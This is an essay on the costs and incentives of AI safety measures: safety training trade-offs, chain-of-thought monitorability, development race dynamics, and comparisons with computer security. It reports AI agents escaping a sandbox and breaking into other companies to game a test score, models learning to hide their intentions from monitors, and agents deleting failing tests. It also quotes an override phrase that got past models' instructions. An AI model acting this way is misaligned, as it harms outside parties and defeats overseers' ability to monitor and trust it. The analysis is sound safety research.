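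A firm's cost per unit sold is *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*, where *a* is the cost that remains with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost from too little safety training, and *β* determines how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. The sum *k* + *n*^*ρ* is the firm's total safety level. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less suited to each firm's business than the firm's own data.

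For example, suppose ten large travel companies use the same model for their chatbots, with *β* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.5. Accidents reduce each company's profit by $100 million divided by its safety level, and its own data costs $10,000 a unit. At level 50, a company loses $2 million to accidents and its data costs $500,000. Each company chooses level 100, where both figures are $1 million and their total is lowest.

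The ten companies would make more money in total if each stopped at a safety level of 50. When accidents raise one company's costs, it sells less and its rivals sell more. If the companies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the rivals gain three quarters of the profit that company loses. The industry therefore loses only $25 million divided by the safety level, and the same calculation gives 50 as its most profitable level. Competing companies invest more than that because each is partly paying to win customers from the others.

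This is excessive only from the shareholders' point of view. Customers benefit when lower costs reduce prices, and the best level is about 97 once the calculation includes this benefit. That figure leaves out any harm to customers that the companies do not pay for. Including that harm would raise the best level further if training can prevent most of it.

The provider has the opposite problem. Suppose its data costs only $1,000 a unit, and it has the same bargaining power as each company. It collects 625 units, which are worth 25 (the square root of 625) to every company, and each company adds 75. Collecting 2,500 units would raise their value to each company from 25 to 50, cost the provider another $1.875 million and save the ten companies a total of $2.5 million. But the provider would recover only half of that saving, $1.25 million, through higher fees, so it stops at 625. The companies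 would be better off paying it to collect more, but each bargains alone.

In this example, users are equally safe either way because the companies make up the difference, though at a higher cost. That changes if the companies' own data costs more than about $25,000 a unit, because they then collect none. The provider's data alone gives everyone a level of 63, compared with about 78 if the provider collected the amount best for itself, the companies and their customers combined. Small deployers with no safety staff are probably closer to this case. The example also assumes a flat fee. If the provider charges by the token, as Anthropic does for Fable 5, it has less reason to invest, and its contribution in the original example falls from 25 to about 20.

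A company that used an open-weight model with only the basic level of safety training would have to supply almost all of the 100 units itself. Tsoy finds that total safety is generally lower in this case, because nobody upstream adds data that benefits everyone.

Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors, not catastrophes. It assumes that firms are alike, that the AI model is not useful enough to drive any of them out of business, and that regulators enforce rules perfectly. It also assumes that more safety data never makes the AI model less useful, which is a serious limitation for content filters because wrongly blocked content is a large part of their downside. Nobody has yet fitted Tsoy's model to data on what firms spend.

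### Older models and weak regulation

Gordon and Loeb's 2002 model of security spending doesn't include a provider or competitors. Tsoy points out that the formula for accident costs is mathematically identical to one of the two families Gordon and Loeb used for breach risk, so some of the results are similar. A travel company that had to buy all its safety data itself would spend about $1 million to reduce a $100 million loss, far below Gordon and Loeb's ceiling of 37 percent of the loss. Tsoy also shows how much of that loss is business lost to competitors, and why a provider might do too little.

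Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari published a more closely related model in 2025, with one provider and one firm. In it, a weak safety rule can reduce investment, perhaps because a provider that knows its customer must meet a legal minimum leaves more of the work to the customer. Tsoy does not find this effect, and attributes the difference to the 2025 model's simpler cost formula and its lack of direct competition and bargaining.

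If a law required a level of 80 in the travel example, nothing would change, because the companies already choose 100. If it required 120, the provider would still collect 625 units and each company would add 95 instead of 75. The increase would cost each company $200,000 and save it about $167,000 in accidents. A much stricter rule could make the AI model unprofitable to use. The two papers' different conclusions about weak rules therefore come from their different assumptions, and regulators have no evidence yet about which assumptions are closer to the truth.

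### Checking the model against the defaults

Google's default fits Tsoy's division of labour fairly well. Google trains the model to be safe for everyone, and each deployer adds whatever its product needs. But Google might have switched the filters off because its training made them unnecessary, or because customers disliked having content wrongly blocked, so we can't tell from the default alone whether Google invested too little.

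Microsoft's approval rule fits less well. A provider that lost nothing from accidents would have no reason to stop a customer from switching off a filter at the customer's own risk, so Microsoft evidently expects accidents to harm it too, perhaps by damaging its reputation. Tsoy also considers a provider that is liable for accidents, and lets it bargain over the firm's safety effort as well as the fee. Microsoft's copyright terms are an example, since Microsoft takes on the liability and requires customers to use certain filters in return.

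In that version of the model, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. This result depends on each firm negotiating its own terms. A start-up that accepts Azure's standard terms cannot offer to pay more for weaker filters, so who is liable may matter a lot for small deployers.

Tsoy's model does not apply to the protections that providers don't let customers control. If someone used a travel company's chatbot to help make a biological weapon, the company would bear a tiny part of the harm, so under the private adoption condition it would pay almost nothing to prevent such misuse. Google and OpenAI keep control of these protections on their hosted models, as Anthropic does with Fable 5's classifiers. Developers of open-weight models lose that control once they publish the weights.

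## Safety measures that may reduce a model's ability

A content filter works outside the model and doesn't change the model's abilities. Developers can also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but this training adjusts the same parameters that the model uses for everything else. A model that learns to refuse questions about weapons may therefore get worse at mathematics.

### Making reasoning models safer

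A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it much better at mathematics and science. Training a model to do this can also make it more willing to answer harmful questions. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much ability a model loses when further training makes it safe again.

The researchers took three openly available models with 32 billion parameters each, built from the same Qwen chat model. They trained each one for five passes through a set of 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. They used two such sets. DirectRefusal gave every question the same kind of short thought followed by a refusal, while a sample of the SafeChain dataset had long reasoning before each answer. The researchers then tested the models on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

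| Model | Measure | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | GPQA accuracy | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| s1.1 | Harmful answers | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | GPQA accuracy | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Harmful answers | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO | GPQA accuracy | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% |
| LIMO | Harmful answers | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

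The s1.1 model was also given two mathematics tests, and its average over all three tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent with DirectRefusal. That is below the 40.8 percent that the Qwen model scored before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered the average by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. LIMO lost 8 points on GPQA with SafeChain and became no safer. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so lost ability was nearly its only drawback.

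A careful developer's model would probably lose less reasoning ability. Huang and colleagues trained their models first for reasoning and then for safety, with no mathematics or science in the second stage. Five rounds of training on short, identical thoughts may have taught the models to stop reasoning. DeepSeek, by contrast, reported that it kept refining its R1 model's reasoning during safety training. The safety benefit may also be smaller than it looks, because one question the researchers treated as harmful only asked for a Spanish swear word.

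### Attempts to shrink the loss

With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost only one point on GPQA, or two of its 198 questions. SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspected that examples close to a model's own way of reasoning reduce its ability less. But SafeChain also improved safety less, and the model still gave harmful answers 42 percent of the time.

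Several later methods try to make models safer without reducing their ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes some of them, such as taking safety examples from an existing reasoning model and filtering them for quality, or freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) proposes a three-stage method that aims to preserve all of the model's general ability. The model first learns to reason about safety, then the researchers select practice questions of moderate difficulty, and finally they reward the model for safe answers that a program can verify.

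*SAVeR$^2$* defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from before to after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. A developer might also count the improvement it could have made to the model with the same effort. If a model scores 60 before and after safety training, but would have scored 62 had the developer used the time for mathematics instead, the tax is zero by the paper's definition and two points by the developer's.

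Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found that the methods available by mid-2025 reduced the loss of ability to a slight one. A slight loss is still a reasonable expectation for the newer methods, and it is far better than losing 31 points.

Some alignment work makes models more useful. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the example of training on human feedback, which was essential to the first AI assistants. But developers sometimes deliberately limit a model's abilities, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2's AI research skills.

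### Alignment pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from the many stories and articles about AIs misbehaving. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and gave one of them extra documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs face high-stakes decisions and choose well.

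The researchers then asked each model to pick between two actions in situations such as designing its own successor. The ordinary model picked the bad action 45 percent of the time, and the model with the extra documents picked it 9 percent of the time. On questions that matched none of the documents, the rates were 40 and 6 percent. Much of the difference remained after later training. When the researchers prompted both models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34 and 9 percent.

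The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49 to 45 percent. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 66 to 55 percent, while the score for following instructions did not change. Adding the documents only towards the end of training reduced the average loss to 2 points. In the version that needed the least extra training, the researchers added 1 billion tokens to the original 550 billion, about 0.2 percent. After the later training, that model picked the bad action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model that had seen the documents throughout. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences may be partly due to chance.

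Some researchers argue that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique with a low "safety tax", which includes both the ability a model loses and the difficulty of adding the technique to existing training. Their method needs more documents but no new algorithm. The slow spread of control-flow integrity, an exploit mitigation, supports including difficulty in the tax.

A safety measure that barely reduces ability is still of little use if its benefit disappears in stronger models. The test models were too weak to work as agents, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. Pachocki lists specially written training data among the alignment methods already in practical use, but warns that its effects may not last through further training. A model that has to achieve very hard goals can learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning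 to justify whatever works.

### The monitorability tax

A reasoning model writes down its steps, called its chain of thought, and people can also use these to check on it. If a coding agent writes that it will delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug, a second model acting as a monitor can read this and alert someone. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict what the model is doing and why. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports 13 evaluations. In almost all of them, reading the reasoning worked substantially better than watching only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor.

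OpenAI also trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. A larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI found that a smaller model could match a larger one that reasoned briefly if the smaller one reasoned for longer. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computation in total, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax.

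Suppose a large model uses 10 units of computation per token, writes 1,000 tokens for a typical task and solves 70 percent of tasks. A smaller model uses 2 units per token but needs 10,000 tokens per task to solve the same 70 percent. The large model uses 10,000 units per task and the smaller one 20,000, so the tax is 100 percent more computation. With 20,000 units, the large model could have written 2,000 tokens and might have solved 73 percent. For a company with a fixed computing budget, the tax would therefore be a loss of 3 percentage points. Users would also wait longer for the smaller model unless it wrote ten times as fast, and OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison.

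If the company spends $100 million a year running the large model, switching would cost it another $100 million a year. Suppose an agent that misbehaved unnoticed would cost the company $2 billion, and readable reasoning would halve the chance of that happening. By the private adoption condition, the switch is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of such an incident is above 10 percent. The company could instead use the smaller model only for the riskiest 5 percent of its work, for an extra $5 million a year. If nearly all the danger is in that work, this is worthwhile when the yearly chance is above about 0.5 percent.

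To get more readable reasoning with less computation, OpenAI tested asking the model follow-up questions after it had answered. This improved monitoring, especially of models that had reasoned only briefly. A developer can ask follow-up questions only about suspicious answers. If 1 percent of answers are questioned, and each round of questions takes as much computation as the original answer, total computation rises by 1 percent.

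### Reasoning that models no longer write down

In December 2025, OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor and that its two large reinforcement learning runs, in which models learned by trial and error, had not significantly reduced monitorability. A year later, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, were more pessimistic in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. They found that models which predict text better after pretraining can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning shows. These measures are indirect, but the team concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

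The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, reached a similar conclusion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

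As AI progresses, developers will probably have to give up more ability to keep a model's reasoning readable. Better text prediction is one of the main ways they improve their models, so a developer that avoided it for the sake of readability would fall further behind with each generation. By contrast, the overhead of memory tagging and control-flow integrity fell as companies worked on them.

Developers can face the same choice when they pick an architecture. A looped model passes its calculations through the same layers several times before it writes each token, so it can do more reasoning without writing more. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports stress tests of a small looped model. Doubling the number of loops from four to eight lowered its monitorability score from 77.9 to 41.8 percent on logic problems and from 40.8 to 23.6 percent on science.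 The score changed little on some other tasks. Looped models were not much harder to monitor than ordinary models of the same size or depth, so looping may be no worse for monitoring than adding layers to get the same ability.

Extra training might restore some of the monitorability that developers lose. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its written reasoning carries information about its answer. This improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less readable, and in others whose reasoning was undamaged. If the training reduces ability only slightly in large models, it would be much easier to adopt than a smaller model that doubles the computing bill.

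### Whether any developer has paid

No developer appears to have said publicly that it released a smaller, slower model because the model's reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI wrote in 2025 only that accepting such a tradeoff "may become necessary".

OpenAI has accepted a different loss. *CoT Monitoring*, its March 2025 paper, used the term "monitorability tax" for the gains a developer gives up by not training the chain of thought directly. A little of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but too much taught them to hide their intentions. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has tried to avoid such training since its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024. To avoid later pressure to make that model's reasoning presentable, OpenAI also hid it from users, who lost a way to check the model's work.

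This is the clearest case of a developer giving up ability to keep a released model's reasoning readable, but nobody has published how much OpenAI gave up. Hiding the reasoning also made the model harder for competitors to copy. Pachocki acknowledges that motive and says monitorability was the bigger priority.

OpenAI has not kept to its rule perfectly. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during training. It found no clear reduction in monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

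GPT-6 Astra suggests that OpenAI is less willing to give up a better architecture. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes press reports that OpenAI built Astra with a new design that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if the reports are true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) had urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitoring. Pachocki was one of that paper's authors, as *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out.

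Pachocki says Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. He says reading the model's reasoning remains critical for studying it, but that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Although a better-aligned model needs less monitoring, OpenAI uses monitoring to find out whether alignment has improved.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which developers are giving up some ability to keep their models' reasoning readable. OpenAI released many of its tests in 2026 so that other companies could report comparable results. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none of them published all four indicators it recommends. A business choosing between their models can compare prices and test scores, but it has no comparable figures for how much each model leaves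 out of its written reasoning.

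## Delaying training or release

A developer that isn't confident it can make a model safe can also delay training it, releasing it, or using it in the company's own research. Engineers can do little to reduce the burden of a delay, unlike the burdens of the safety measures in the earlier cases. Anthropic's engineers removed most of the extra computation for its classifiers, but better engineering can't shorten a 60-day waiting period. The same wait also gives up more progress as AI development speeds up. If AI improves twice as fast, a 60-day wait gives up as much progress as a 120-day wait did before.

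Rivals can also use a delay to catch up or pull ahead. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers six weeks a long time in a race where the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by waiting six weeks.

### Two developers

Suppose developers A and B have each nearly finished a new model, and three more months of work would make both models safe. If both release now, each earns $10 billion. If both wait, each earns $9 billion, because they lose three months of sales. If only one waits, the other wins customers and earns $13 billion, while the one that waited earns $7 billion.

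An early release by either developer creates a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cost each of them $30 billion, and a second early release adds nothing to that risk. Each therefore has an expected loss of $3 billion unless both wait. After subtracting it, they earn:

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A $9 billion, B $9 billion | A $4 billion, B $10 billion |
| A releases now | A $10 billion, B $4 billion | A $7 billion, B $7 billion |

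Each developer would rather both wait than both release. But A earns $1 billion more by releasing if B waits, and $3 billion more if B releases. B faces the same choice, so both release and end up with $7 billion instead of $9 billion. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the AI companies.

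A law could fine anyone who releases early. A fine of $2 billion would be enough if each developer trusted the other to obey, because going first would then earn $8 billion, less than waiting. But a developer that expected its rival to break the law would break it too, because it would earn $5 billion by releasing early and only $4 billion by waiting. A fine above $3 billion would make waiting the better choice whatever the other developer did. If regulators caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to be above $6 billion.

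An agreement can work without a fine if each developer can quickly find out that the other has broken it. Suppose inspectors inside each company would report an early release within a week, and the other developer could then release immediately. The cheating developer's lead would shrink from 13 weeks to one, and its value from $3 billion to about $0.2 billion. Cheating would earn about $7.2 billion, less than the $9 billion from waiting.

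The prospect of a worse accident can give developers a reason to keep a promise to wait, but it doesn't give a developer a reason to wait when it expects its rival to release. If an accident would cost each developer $60 billion, going first against a rival that waits earns only $7 billion, so neither has a reason to break the promise. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon with a similar result, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the cost of the risk exceeds the advantage of going first. But if A expects B to release anyway, A still earns $3 billion more by releasing too, because it bears the same risk either way. Tan calls this the cancellation effect, and it holds however terrible the accident would be.

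Tan's model assumes that the race is already under way and that the winner takes nearly everything. Tan proposes either making developers liable for the harm or making the winner share its prize. In the example with the $30 billion accident, if a developer that went first had to hand over $2 billion of its $13 billion, it would earn more by waiting, provided its rival also waited. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. That may be too pessimistic for the present market, where a company in second place can still earn billions.

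### Promises that depend on rivals

Many developers have published safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and notes that most such efforts remain voluntary.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability, including help with biological and chemical weapons. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause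 drew criticism.

The third condition may be easier to meet than it sounds. If a rival's unprotected model already gives criminals what they want, a second unprotected model adds little risk, as in the example above. The least careful developer could then set the standard for everyone. But a rival that knows OpenAI will respond has less to gain from going first. This deters the rival only if OpenAI can respond quickly, and confirming that the risks have changed could take time.

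In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to delay training or release if a model became dangerous enough to need certain protections and they were not ready. The company always kept the right to revise its promises if competitors did not make similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, relies less on hard commitments and more on recommendations for the whole industry, a public roadmap of safety work and regular risk reports. It also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

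GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments Anthropic won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It adds that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. A promise that depends on rivals' behaviour needs better evidence than self-reporting, because each company has to know what the others are doing.

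### What developers have done

Competition may already have shortened some safety testing. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. A developer can also avoid a delay by accepting the drawbacks of another safety measure, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5 with very broad blocks instead of holding it back.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios. The pause is some evidence against Tan's prediction about smaller disasters, though it is a much smaller concession than leaving the race.

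Anthropic announced several delays on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. It had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to make the model harder to steal and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific security incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on two further delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of its most advanced new models until its classifiers against misuse improved, and had limited its staff's use of one model while it continued testing.

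Earlier that month, Anthropic had said it met a threshold in its safety policy for AI speeding up AI research. Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the threshold concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and that Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. The company is now moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved.

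Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If investors had expected the delay to do serious commercial damage, the shares would probably have fallen. But this is only one morning's trading, and the announcement also called for laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors, which may also have lifted the price.

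### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI backed the effort in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter asked for the ability to slow down later and did not require any company to slow down now, so OpenAI gave up little by supporting it.

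In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models now, and thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they used it for alignment work. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company.

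The evaluators would do the job of the inspectors in the two-developer example. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the call within hours, according to Parekh, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not. Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales without protecting it from any competitor.

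*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would partly address recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Amodei suggests that a company should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work.

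Suppose a developer finishes a significantly better model every 75 days. With a 14-day wait, it can't use its newest model in this research for about a fifth of the time. With a 90-day wait, its research is always at least one generation behind, because the next model is finished before the wait for the last one ends.

Amodei also discusses two broader ways governments could slow the industry down. They could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block the training and release of models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer. It also lets engineers shorten the delay, unlike a fixed waiting period. However, a company that can proceed once its model passes a test has a strong reason to argue that the model has passed, so the rule depends heavily on independent testing.

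### Too little, or too convenient

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he assumes that Anthropic will be unable to stop AI after six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then postpone a catastrophe by 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop even if its competitors don't.

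Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Part of the disagreement is about how the risks from separate releases combine. In the example above, one early release creates all the danger, so A protects nobody by waiting while B releases. If each early release carried an independent 10 percent chance of an accident, A could reduce the chance of at least one accident from 19 to 10 percent by waiting alone. Häggström's case for stopping alone is much stronger if the risks are independent.

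Other critics suspect the slowdown would serve Anthropic's own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that the company asking for a slowdown is winning. According to Axios, in *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He meant that the companies would shape the law to serve themselves.

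The proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden most small competitors. But they would start to apply to a challenger just as it began to threaten the leaders. A waiting period could still hurt the leader most, since it would have to keep the best model out of its own research. Anthropic's willingness to delay its own training is evidence against the charge of self-interest, though six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with what a law might require of everyone.

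### Government access before release

The US government already has early access to some models. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving it access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which gives developers another reason to cooperate.

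Early access need not cause delay if the government tests a model while the company finishes its own tests. A company that would otherwise release the model after ten days could have to wait up to 20 days longer. It would lose less to its rivals if they gave the government the same access, but it cannot easily check whether they do. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

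In September, six AI companies also signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could help companies trust one another if they share the results, but a voluntary accord does not impose the fine that would make waiting worthwhile when a rival releases. Congress may go further in 2027, since the Democratic leader in the House has called AI regulation a top priority for his party's new majority.

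### When operating systems slowed down together

The makers of Linux, Windows and macOS adopted page-table isolation against Meltdown at nearly the same time, even though it slowed their systems. Each had a good reason to adopt it even if the others did not, so they were probably not in a prisoner's dilemma. Meltdown could expose their own customers' passwords and private data, and a company that kept its system fast but vulnerable would probably have lost customers once the flaw became public.

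Several other things made the decision easier. Developers knew what to build and could prepare it while the flaw was still secret. Only a few organisations had to act. The slowdown was small for most users, and it did not put an operating system further behind its rivals every month. Anyone could read the Linux code or measure the slowdown to check whether a system had the protection.

Intel had enough private motive to help write the Linux version, even though that version did not slow down computers with AMD processors. AI developers have less reason to act alone, because they don't know how many weeks of work would make their next model safe, and an unsafe model may sell well until something goes wrong.

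## How far the security record carries over to AI

Much of the harm from AI systems, as from insecure software, falls on outsiders. In both fields, attackers adapt to each new defence and most people keep the default settings. But exploit mitigations rarely guarded against losses as large as those AI developers worry about, and writers who have compared the fields disagree about how far the lessons carry over.

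### The case for the comparison

*Security Mindset*, a 2022 post by a professional who had attacked and defended computer systems since 2000, draws lessons from security for AI alignment. The writer found that the best predictor of security defects in an organisation's software was how strongly its leaders supported security, above all through incentives. One employer threatened to fire developers who marked a security defect as closed without fixing it. Outside pressure had less effect. The retailer TJX had one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions in fines, but its share price soon recovered.

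The post also supports the emphasis on defaults. The writer eventually found fixes that worked at scale for roughly 80 percent of web application vulnerabilities because they made it impossible for a developer to introduce the flaw.

Anderson adds in *Liability and Computer Security* that many security systems exist as much to shed liability as to reduce risk. Banks, for instance, used them to shift losses onto customers. Claude Code prompts people who skip its checks to accept responsibility, which may serve a similar purpose. An organisation may therefore adopt a safeguard without having judged it effective.

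In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) focus on how attackers adapt. They compare prompt injection with memory corruption because in both cases the system fails to keep data separate from instructions. A program can treat part of an overlong user name as a return address, much as a model can treat a sentence in an email as a command. The phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" got past the developer's instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers design models for safety from the start, because a new jailbreak takes far less effort than a new defence.

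Their prediction fits the training they criticise better than it fits classifiers, because training a model to refuse one known jailbreak is like patching one bug, while a classifier covers a whole subject. People still get past classifiers, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5's, but the failed attempts on Anthropic's early prototype suggest that this takes much more work.

### The case against

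Readers raised several objections to the practitioner's post in the discussion *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*. One reader pointed out that a few people knew the right fix for cross-site scripting from the start, which is not true of alignment. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in its visitors' browsers. The practitioner replied that even the small security community had been slow to spread the fix, so the average machine-learning engineer would probably do unsafe things for a long time. But the practitioner also conceded that alignment is "oblique or orthogonal" to security in many ways, and could imagine people solving alignment first.

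The adoption record is only a partial guide to spending on AI safety. Stack cookies and page-table isolation already existed when companies decided whether to pay for them. A developer can buy a classifier or a sandbox in much the same way, but nobody yet sells a reliable method for aligning a much more capable model, so the developer would have to pay for research that might fail.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope raises a different objection in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argues that security engineers assume someone is hunting for any flaw, but the training process is not an adversary. Pope accepts that a misaligned model could become one. On this view, the security record is a good guide to defences against criminals or a disobedient agent, but a poorer guide to methods that try to prevent disobedience, such as alignment pretraining.

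Security's record with standards is discouraging. Baker's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* traces the problem to the 1960s, when people began to share computers and defence agencies worried about their secrets. Many experts wanted to set standards and test systems against them. Baker calls the result "at best a partial success" and thinks its failures may tell us a lot about AI standards. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) describes one failure, in which the US government and software makers invested heavily in evaluating products against official criteria, then largely abandoned the scheme.

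Stack cookies needed no such scheme because distributors could turn them on with a compiler setting, but Amodei's proposal to block models whose safety lags behind their abilities does need one. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports Baker's warning that early design choices are hard to undo. It adds that cybersecurity testing often informs people about risks instead of triggering enforcement, whereas aviation and medicine require tests before a product goes on sale. Those stricter rules give more assurance but are slow to adapt.

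### Who can refuse a safeguard

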